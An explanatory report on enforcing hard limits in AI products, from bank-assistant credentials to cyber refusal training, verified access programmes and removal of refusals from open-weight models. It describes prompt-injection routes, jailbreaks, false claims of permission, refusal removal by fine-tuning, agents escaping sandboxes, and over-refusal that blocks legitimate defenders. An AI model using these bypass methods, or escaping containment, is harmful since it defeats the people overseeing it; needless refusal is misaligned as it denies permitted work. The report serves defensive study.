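# Hard capability limits in AI products: trained refusals, missing functions, closed data paths and fixed rate limits

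## What makes a limit hard

A hard limit on an AI product is a restriction enforced by something that neither the user nor the model can change while the system is running. Companies use hard limits when relying on the model to follow written instructions is not enough. Some leave functions out of the interface that customers use, or switch off tools such as web browsing. Others give the system a password that opens only part of a database, or cap how much anyone can do in an hour.

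The choice matters more now that many AI products are agents, systems that act in several steps by calling tools such as a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on its mistakes before people can correct them. The security community OWASP ranks the risks in applications built on language models. Its 2026 list moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The term means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Announcing the list, OWASP (2026) quoted its founder, Steve Wilson, who advised companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and to put enforceable controls around it.

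### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose a bank puts a support assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts and explain charges. The bank has one firm rule, that the assistant must never move money. Before a customer gets an answer about a card payment, the request passes through most of the places where the bank could enforce this rule.

A large language model generates the text of the answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The bank probably rents the model from a developer, which runs it on its own machines and offers it through an API, an interface that lets programs use a service. Each function in an API is called an endpoint. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models.

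The bank's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, in front of the customer's question. The model receives both as one stretch of text. A classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden, may check the question on its way in and the answer on its way out.

To look up the payment, the model calls a tool by writing out the tool's name and the values to fill in, such as an account number and a date. Ordinary program code runs the call. The tool presents a credential (a password, key or token) to the bank's data stores, the databases that hold balances and transactions. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions it authorises. Whoever administers the machines that run all this can usually read what is on them, which is why Apple built the servers described in its *Private Cloud Compute* without remote administrator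 access.

No single company controls all these parts. The developer sets the weights, while the bank writes the system prompt, picks the tools and issues the credentials. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### One rule, enforced five ways

The easiest way for the bank to enforce its rule is to write it into the system prompt, but someone can defeat that with words alone. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). A database engine can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Nothing inside the model distinguishes the bank's instructions from the customer's input.

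Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave three models from different families a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 proposed operations five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of those that Jing had disguised, for instance by writing a protected file's location in an unusual form. One model treated a bare "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation, while the other two demanded confirmation even for legitimate deletions. Even with randomness set to the minimum, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. Jing concluded that a prompt can request behavior but cannot enforce it.

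Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, until it declines requests to move money. A customer of the bank cannot remove that tendency, because doing so requires changing the weights again. The customer could still get past it once with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse.

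A model's learned tendency to resist attacks gives way more often as attempts add up. This is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 facing malicious instructions planted in coding material: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports rates for the later Opus 4.7, on a different test, of about 0.1% on single attempts and 5–6% after a hundred. The two tests are not comparable, and both concern planted instructions rather than forbidden requests.

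A classifier runs outside the model, and customers can't edit it, but they write the text it classifies, so they can look for wording that gets through. If it blocks "transfer £500 to my brother", it may miss "settle up with my brother". Narisetty and colleagues recount an earlier study in which researchers attacked twelve published defences, including filters, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Tightening the classifier leads to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones, such as a question about how long a transfer takes.

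The bank could also leave out the transfer function. The model might still write that it has sent £500, and the customer might believe it, but there is no code to make the transfer. To move the money, someone has to change the bank's software or find another function with the same effect. The limit tends to fail in the second way, because a refund tool also moves money and a tool that runs any database command can do nearly anything. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* therefore advises developers to avoid open-ended tools and build narrow ones. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version, a customer service bot whose model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the last order.

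Finally, the bank can give the assistant a credential that only lets it read balances and transactions. The bank's ledger, which is outside the assistant, then checks each call. If a developer adds a transfer tool by mistake, the ledger still rejects the call. To get past this limit, someone has to steal a credential with broader permissions, find one left unsecured or persuade an administrator to issue one.

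| How the bank enforces the rule | What someone has to change | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The words that the model reads | Any customer, and anyone whose text reaches the assistant |
| Refusal training | The weights, or for a single conversation the words | The developer or anyone with a copy of the weights; any customer with a working jailbreak |
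| Classifier | The filter's verdict | Anyone who finds a wording that it lets through |
| No transfer function | The code | The bank's developers |
| No credential for transfers | The credential | The bank's administrators, or a thief with a stronger key |

Moving enforcement out of the model measurably reduces successful attacks. Jing built a gate of ordinary program code between an agent and a computer's operating system, and tested it on 313 cases. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time with no gate and 7.7% with the full system. Without the system's sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach, the rate was 30.8%. The full system also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

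Code also has mistakes. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, built a similar gate with a ceiling on payments. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "NaN", the special value computers use for "not a number", because a naive test of whether NaN exceeds the ceiling comes out false. A hard limit can therefore fail without anyone changing anything, if an attacker finds a bug first.

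### "Cannot" depends on who is trying

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) asks whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's current permissions, but also on whether O'Hara can change them, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, a read-only key prevents the bank's assistant from moving money, but it offers little protection if the assistant can also reach the page where the bank issues keys.

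How hard a limit is also depends on how much work it takes to break. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can try them all in less than half a second. A claim that a limit is secure should therefore specify the adversary. Five adversaries cover the cases in this report.

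The *mistaken user or agent* means no harm. For example, a customer asks the assistant to "sort out" an overdraft, and the assistant decides to empty the savings account. Almost any obstacle to the usual way of doing this will stop it, because nobody is trying to get around the obstacle. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many computers of their day had obstacles like this and warned against calling them security. But a capable agent may look for a way around an obstacle even when it is only trying to finish its task. Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

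An *agent hijacked by prompt injection* follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in content it reads, against its user's interest. An attacker could send the bank's customer one penny and write the instructions in the payment reference, where the assistant will read them while looking up transactions. Mellafe Zuvic writes that this adversary "controls content, not code". The attacker cannot alter the weights or the ledger's checks, but can use every tool and credential that the agent holds. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

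Models vary considerably in how often they follow a planted instruction. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models in which the instruction was disguised as a necessary part of the task. The cheaper models, which a company might choose for a busy support desk, attempted the unauthorised action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for the developers' flagship models.

Users can also be tricked into delivering an attack themselves. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into a coding agent. Among routine steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send it to an outside address, which security engineers call exfiltration. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a filter that checks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that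 only limits on the agent's surroundings, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the file out of reach, would have stopped the attack.

The *misuser with an account* wants the forbidden result and has the same access as any customer. They can reword a request indefinitely, try again tomorrow and open more accounts. A rate limit, which caps how many requests or actions are allowed in a given time, makes these repeated attempts take more time and effort.

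The *misuser with the weights* runs a copy of the model on a private machine, without the developer's classifiers or system prompt, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. This poses little risk to the bank, because a copy of the model gives no access to the ledger. The risk is far more serious for a developer worried that its model could explain how to build a weapon, because that knowledge is in the weights.

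The *insider* works for the bank or the developer, and can change code, issue credentials or read the data stores. Each of the bank's five methods fails against some insider. Companies can make the insider's job harder by dividing authority so that no one person can both write and approve a change.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection, and two of them recur throughout this subject. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. An airline's booking clerk, for example, needs to make and cancel reservations but not to print the full passenger list. The bank's read-only credential follows the same rule. It limits the damage from any failure, so the bank doesn't need to predict whether the cause will be a model's mistake or a planted instruction.

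Complete mediation is the rule that every route to a protected action must go through the same check. For the bank, this means that requests from the mobile app, the branch terminals and the assistant's refund tool must all pass the ledger's check before any money moves.

The check also has to cover the exact action about to happen. Mellafe Zuvic examined three software kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values the model fills in are permitted. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, a simulated hijacked model issued a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. The account number was in the right format, and the default setup did not check who owned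 the account.

A limit can also fail because of timing. An early version of Jing's gate approved a described action without checking the file that would carry it out, so an attacker could get approval, swap the file and run something else. In another version, an attacker could use one approval twice. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned designers to be sceptical of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

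### Where refusal training belongs

Lists of safeguards often include refusal training alongside limits on access. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the examples in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with registered API users. Refusal training on a hosted model technically meets the definition of a hard limit, since neither the customer nor the model can change the weights during a conversation.

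A model's weights make a refusal very likely after some texts and less likely after others, and the customer supplies the text. The weights contain no rule that a program looks up and applies. Anthropic similarly says that prompts, classifiers and training shape what an agent "tends to do", while its surroundings determine what it can reach. Refusal training produces a learned tendency, stored where the customer cannot access it. The cases below test how much that matters, beginning with models that refuse to help with cyberattacks.

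## Hosted models trained to refuse cyberattack requests

OpenAI and Anthropic use trained refusals and classifiers to stop criminals from using their hosted models to break into computers. This approach is hard to apply to cyberattacks because security staff need much of the same help that criminals want.

### How developers train a refusal

The developer first writes a policy on what the model should refuse. Anthropic published one for the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The policy forbids help with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and with sabotage of power or water systems. It allows help with debugging, installing security updates and responding to a break-in.

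Next, the developer collects example prompts, including both forbidden requests and harmless ones that look similar, so that the model can learn the difference. These might include a request to write ransomware and a request to explain how ransomware spreads for a staff training course. Each prompt has a target answer, in this case a refusal for the first and a full explanation for the second.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to make the target answers more likely. At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training minimises this loss:

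$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of its target answer, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of the answer before that token. A target token adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The formula has no term for harm, so whether it trains the model to refuse a prompt or answer it depends only on the examples.

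After this, developers usually train on preferences. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and graders, who may be people or another AI model, pick the better ones. They prefer a refusal when the request is forbidden and a useful answer when it is harmless. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to maximise

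$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the probabilities it had before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The score must also reward useful answers, because a model that only lost points for harmful ones would do best by refusing everything.

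### Why a trained refusal is a probability

All this training changes how likely each next token is. The software that runs the model usually picks the token at random, weighted by those probabilities. An answer that happens to begin "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins "Sure" probably won't.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that already had refusal training. They took 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak-style prompts, and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful.

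The model gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of the prompts and only harmful answers to five. For the other 2,388, almost half of the total, it gave a harmful answer on some tries and a safe one on others, so a user who gets a safe answer may get a harmful one by sending the same prompt again. On 741 of these prompts, fewer than 5% of the answers were harmful, and on 115, at least 80% were. Even the 2,607 prompts that produced no harmful answers may not be safe, because zero harmful answers in 64 tries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.6%.

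### The cost in harmless requests

More training can lower these failure rates. Gupta and colleagues took the 2,388 prompts with mixed results and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,194 of these pairs, either the hardest half or a random half. Attack success on a separate set of WildJailbreak prompts fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%.

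But the model also began to refuse harmless requests. It refused 74–84% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks because they use role-play or a hypothetical story, up from 20–22% before, so it had largely learned to refuse prompts in that style. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal by only 8 to 10 percentage points, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak examples rather than fine-tuning itself.

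To fix this, the researchers alternated the jailbreak examples with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style, each paired with a helpful answer.

| Extra training of the 8B model | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
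| Random half | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Mixing recovered a good part of the loss, but even in the best result the model refused more harmless prompts than it did at the start. A smaller model with 3 billion weights did worse. Its refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style prompts reached 90–94%, and mixing lowered it only to 52–72%.

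Gupta and colleagues tested only these two small models from one family, so the exact figures may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell. The attack figures count one answer per prompt, built from the most probable token at each step, so they don't include what an attacker gains by trying again. In the last two columns of the table, the untouched model refused 4.5% of one set of harmless prompts and 22% of another, so an over-refusal rate means little unless the developer also describes the prompts.

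Commercial models sometimes show the same trade-off. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. But better training can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

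### Classifiers before and after the model

Classifying the answer as well as the request is useful because the answer may reveal a purpose that was not clear from the request. According to SC Media, the first stage of Fable 5's safeguards screens the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for signs of misuse. A second stage applies a classifier.

When the classifier flags a forbidden request, ordinary program code blocks it, and the model cannot change that. Fable 5's users get a notice, and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic reported that, because of this rerouting, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability. The underlying model is far more capable, and Anthropic offers it with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to selected partners who defend computer systems.

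The classifier's verdict is a learned guess, so Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. This catches more harmful requests, and a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier tends to reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

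Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

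Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found they could produce the same results, which suggests the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and service resumed on July 1. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps separate the effect of classifiers from the effect of training. It reports how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its classifiers on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and perform better on security tasks, completed 95.0%.

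On this test, nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. But one of OpenAI's sample prompts is an open request for a tool that gets around the password store on a Mac. Requests this open are the easiest for a trained model to recognise, and refusals of them are little evidence of how much classifiers add when an attacker disguises the request.

### When defence and attack need the same answer

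If a user asks the model to find security flaws in a program, the answer could help the program's owner fix them or help an attacker break in. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 therefore has two categories between forbidden and harmless. Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems open to the public and finding flaws that other tools can already find. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and moving from one compromised machine to the next.

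Professional security testers routinely do all the work in the high-risk category. Anthropic writes that whether this work is a crime depends on who does it and under what authorisation. A model that sees only text can't verify either, because a criminal can make the same claims in a prompt as a legitimate tester. Anthropic decided to block the high-risk category for Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict access to people it trusts.

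What the policy blocks also depends on what other models can do. For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. It aimed to allow the rest because it reasoned that defenders gain more than attackers from common knowledge. Anthropic later relaxed this policy. It says Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, although the model's classifiers still have a wide safety margin.

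### What attackers' own logs contain

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log prompts on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, collected attackers' logs and published its analysis on August 4, 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

Talos concluded that the safeguards "did not provide much protection" across models and platforms. It found no sophisticated tricks. Most often the attackers said they had permission, and the model complied. Others split the work into pieces, so that no request looked harmful to a system that checked each one separately.

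Some refusals came too late. One person with little programming knowledge asked for software to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to refuse as signs mounted that the person controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, but it had already supplied the basic software. In another case, a model told the operator of a bulk mailing scheme that the plan was close to phishing, but withdrew the objection after the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of the site.

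Refusals had some effect. Several models asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one refused to alter live systems whatever the user said about a bug bounty (a reward that companies pay for reports of flaws). But after persistent refusals, one attacker switched to a model without such training, which did the work. Talos also found that novices ended up with crude tools they could barely maintain, while experienced attackers built effective ones.

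The logs can't be used to estimate how often refusals stop attackers, because they come from attackers careless enough to expose their files, and a person who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to collect. For one credential-stealing operation, Talos had the attacker's instruction files and tools but no record of the conversation. In the material on security testing, Talos often could not tell whether the user was a criminal or a professional with a client. The study also predates Astra and the stricter refusal training OpenAI gave it. Still, the logs are good evidence that an unsupported claim of permission has often been enough to get a model to help.

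### Verified access

The obvious remedy is to check a user's identity outside the conversation, and both companies now do this. A customer applies, and the company checks who they are and then relaxes the safeguards on their account. Typing a false claim into a prompt does not change the account's status.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. In June, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offered three levels of access based on its GPT-5.5 models. In August, OpenAI reorganised it into two tiers under the name Daybreak.

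| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
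| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking security updates |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

The checks get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply evidence of its security programme and its testers' experience. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers because they might pass the capabilities on.

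Even for approved customers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent in every tier. It also keeps its safeguards in other fields, such as biology. OpenAI bans customers from working on systems they neither own nor have permission to test, reselling their access or building it into products for others. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval in addition to Red.

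A thief who took over an approved account would get its relaxed safeguards, so OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will no longer accept ordinary API keys even in the lowest tier. The company also requires most members to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

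These programmes verify the customer much more thoroughly than they verify a tester's permission to attack a particular system. For that, they still rely largely on the tester's own confirmation, backed by monitoring and the threat of losing access. Approval makes refusals less likely, but OpenAI warns members that they may still encounter both classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself.

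### Defenders' complaints and the providers' reasons

Security staff say the safeguards interfere with their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Cisco Talos calls this the "safety penalty" and gives an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was dealing with a break-in. The company's main hosted model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. This is awkward for the providers, because attackers in the prompt logs got help by lying.

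Verified access mainly helps people who apply before they need it, because even two days is a long wait during a break-in. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Claude Code blocked a request and displayed a link to Anthropic's application form. Approval for dual-use work arrived a few days later. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, and says that high demand is slowing Red Team decisions.

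Membership has not always prevented refusals either. Researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's earlier specialised model, complained that it kept refusing requests. OpenAI's own test supports their complaints, since the model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

Anthropic says it expected the blocks on Fable 5 to frustrate users and accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Its *Usage Policy* adds that a block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. The company's reason is that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

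This reasoning is strongest for abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. The case for blocking routine work is much weaker, because criminals can use a model without safeguards while defenders lose time. Anthropic tried to draw this distinction with its rule for Fable 5, which allowed the discovery of flaws that other models could already find. The safety margin partly undid the rule by blocking many of the requests it allowed.

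### Safeguard tests in 2026

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. It got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over many steps.

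OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it continues to search and retest while the model is in use. It put more effort into refusal training for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and later detection to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

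Anthropic concluded from its tests of Fable 5 that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". By the end of June 2026, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The later Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

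An attack success rate counts a trivial bypass and a disastrous one equally. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are therefore drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's rating depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is rated 0 overall.

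Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

When someone reports a serious jailbreak, OpenAI or Anthropic can retrain the model or add a classifier, and every customer gets the change because they all use the company's own copy. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

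## Downloadable models: removing the refusal, or never teaching the knowledge

The developer's checks don't apply when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, and those people can use the same method that trained the model to refuse requests to train it to comply with them.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, group safeguards into four kinds: limiting what a model knows, training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and controlling who can use it. Filters and access controls only work while the developer runs the model. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on refusals or on missing knowledge, and has to get them right before release.

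Users can remove a refusal from a downloadable model by changing its weights, so the refusal isn't a hard limit. Missing knowledge is closer to a hard limit, because users have to find the knowledge elsewhere and supply it to the model.

### The gap between refusing and not knowing

To measure how much capability refusals suppress, Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned each of Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous questions about biological weapons. After fine-tuning, the rate was as high as 95%.

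Removing the refusals barely changed what the models knew. The researchers tested this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with harmless questions on biology relevant to weapons. The smallest model scored about 55% and the largest about 85%, with or without refusals. Refusal training had stopped the models from sharing the knowledge but had left it in the weights.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two results to estimate how dangerous a model is in practice. A model that gets 85% of the questions right and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If it complies with 95%, it scores 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Without refusals, the score rose with size because larger models know more. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern. A developer that tests only the version that refuses would miss this increase in danger with size.

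The score is a rough guide, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right and a model that passes a harmless quiz may not be able to give working instructions for a weapon. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at other things, with ratings of their answers to trivia questions falling by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. But the researchers could also remove refusals without training, by editing out a pattern in the model's activations that leads to a refusal, and this left the quality of answers almost unchanged.

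### Defences against fine-tuning

Several groups have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Their success depends heavily on who controls the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model for its customers can inspect their examples, add its own or stop offering the service, but someone with a private copy of the model's weights can fine-tune it without these safeguards.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that models have separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing. Many jailbreaks suppress one or both. HARC fine-tunes a model to make the two signals rise together, so an attacker has to suppress both. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average harmfulness of answers to four kinds of jailbreak from 0.43 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's over-refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on one test and rose slightly on another.

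HARC is designed to stop attackers who can only write prompts. In a test against an attacker with the model's weights, about 160 harmful examples were enough to return the model to its undefended behaviour. Ordinary refusal training failed at about the same point. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, kept some of its effect until about 400 examples.

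A third method, RepBend, was never undone in this test, but even before the test, it made the model refuse 88% of harmless prompts on one benchmark. Chua and colleagues argue that because HARC changes only a small part of what the model computes, it does little damage to the model's other abilities but is also easy to undo.

The difference between 160 examples and 400 matters little in practice. Researchers have published datasets with thousands of harmful examples, so an attacker doesn't have to write any.

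### Protecting the layers where refusal happens

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. If refusal depends on particular layers, a defender could try to protect only those. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on six models from four families.

The researchers first removed the models' refusals by fine-tuning them on harmful examples. Then they ran each fine-tuned model alongside its original and copied the original's internal state into it, one layer at a time. Copying from a shallow layer had little effect, but copying from beyond a certain depth made the fine-tuned model refuse again. This suggested that the layers up to that depth were the ones to protect.

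The researchers froze those layers (18 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B) so that fine-tuning could not change them, then repeated the attack. The defence worked against ten harmful examples but had failed by 25, because fine-tuning broke refusal in the layers that were not frozen. With 100 examples, refusal of harmful requests fell from more than 90% to between 0% and 3% on all six models.

Freezing did reduce the harm somewhat. On all six models, a classifier rated fewer answers unsafe than after an unrestricted attack. The reduction was small on Llama but large on OLMo-2-13B, where the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Some answers that no longer counted as refusals still contained legal or ethical warnings.

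Freezing also works only if a provider controls the fine-tuning, as Lee and colleagues assume, because anyone with the weights can unfreeze the layers. The method is more useful when a customer includes harmful training examples by accident. When 5% of a customer's 100 examples were harmful, the frozen model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8–14%, so a customer can get past the method by deliberately including more harmful examples.

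They also tried to repair models after the attack by removing the two largest components of the change in the weights. This restored refusals on four models after short fine-tuning runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary variations in training made the repair less effective, and an attacker who spread the change over more components defeated it. The repair also requires access to the damaged copy, and an attacker working in private has no reason to provide it.

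*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes another method, which penalises changes to the internal patterns involved in refusal while the model learns a new task. Models fine-tuned this way resisted attacks about as well as the originals. The method could help a company adapt a downloaded model without weakening its refusals. In ordinary fine-tuning, the paper found, just ten harmful examples quickly degraded Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. The method doesn't stop attackers, because they can fine-tune the model without it.

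### Building refusals in during pretraining

Developers usually train a model to refuse requests after pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Refusal training uses far fewer examples. Some researchers suspect that refusals are easy to remove because this later training changes little of what the model learned in pretraining, so they have tried to start safety training earlier.

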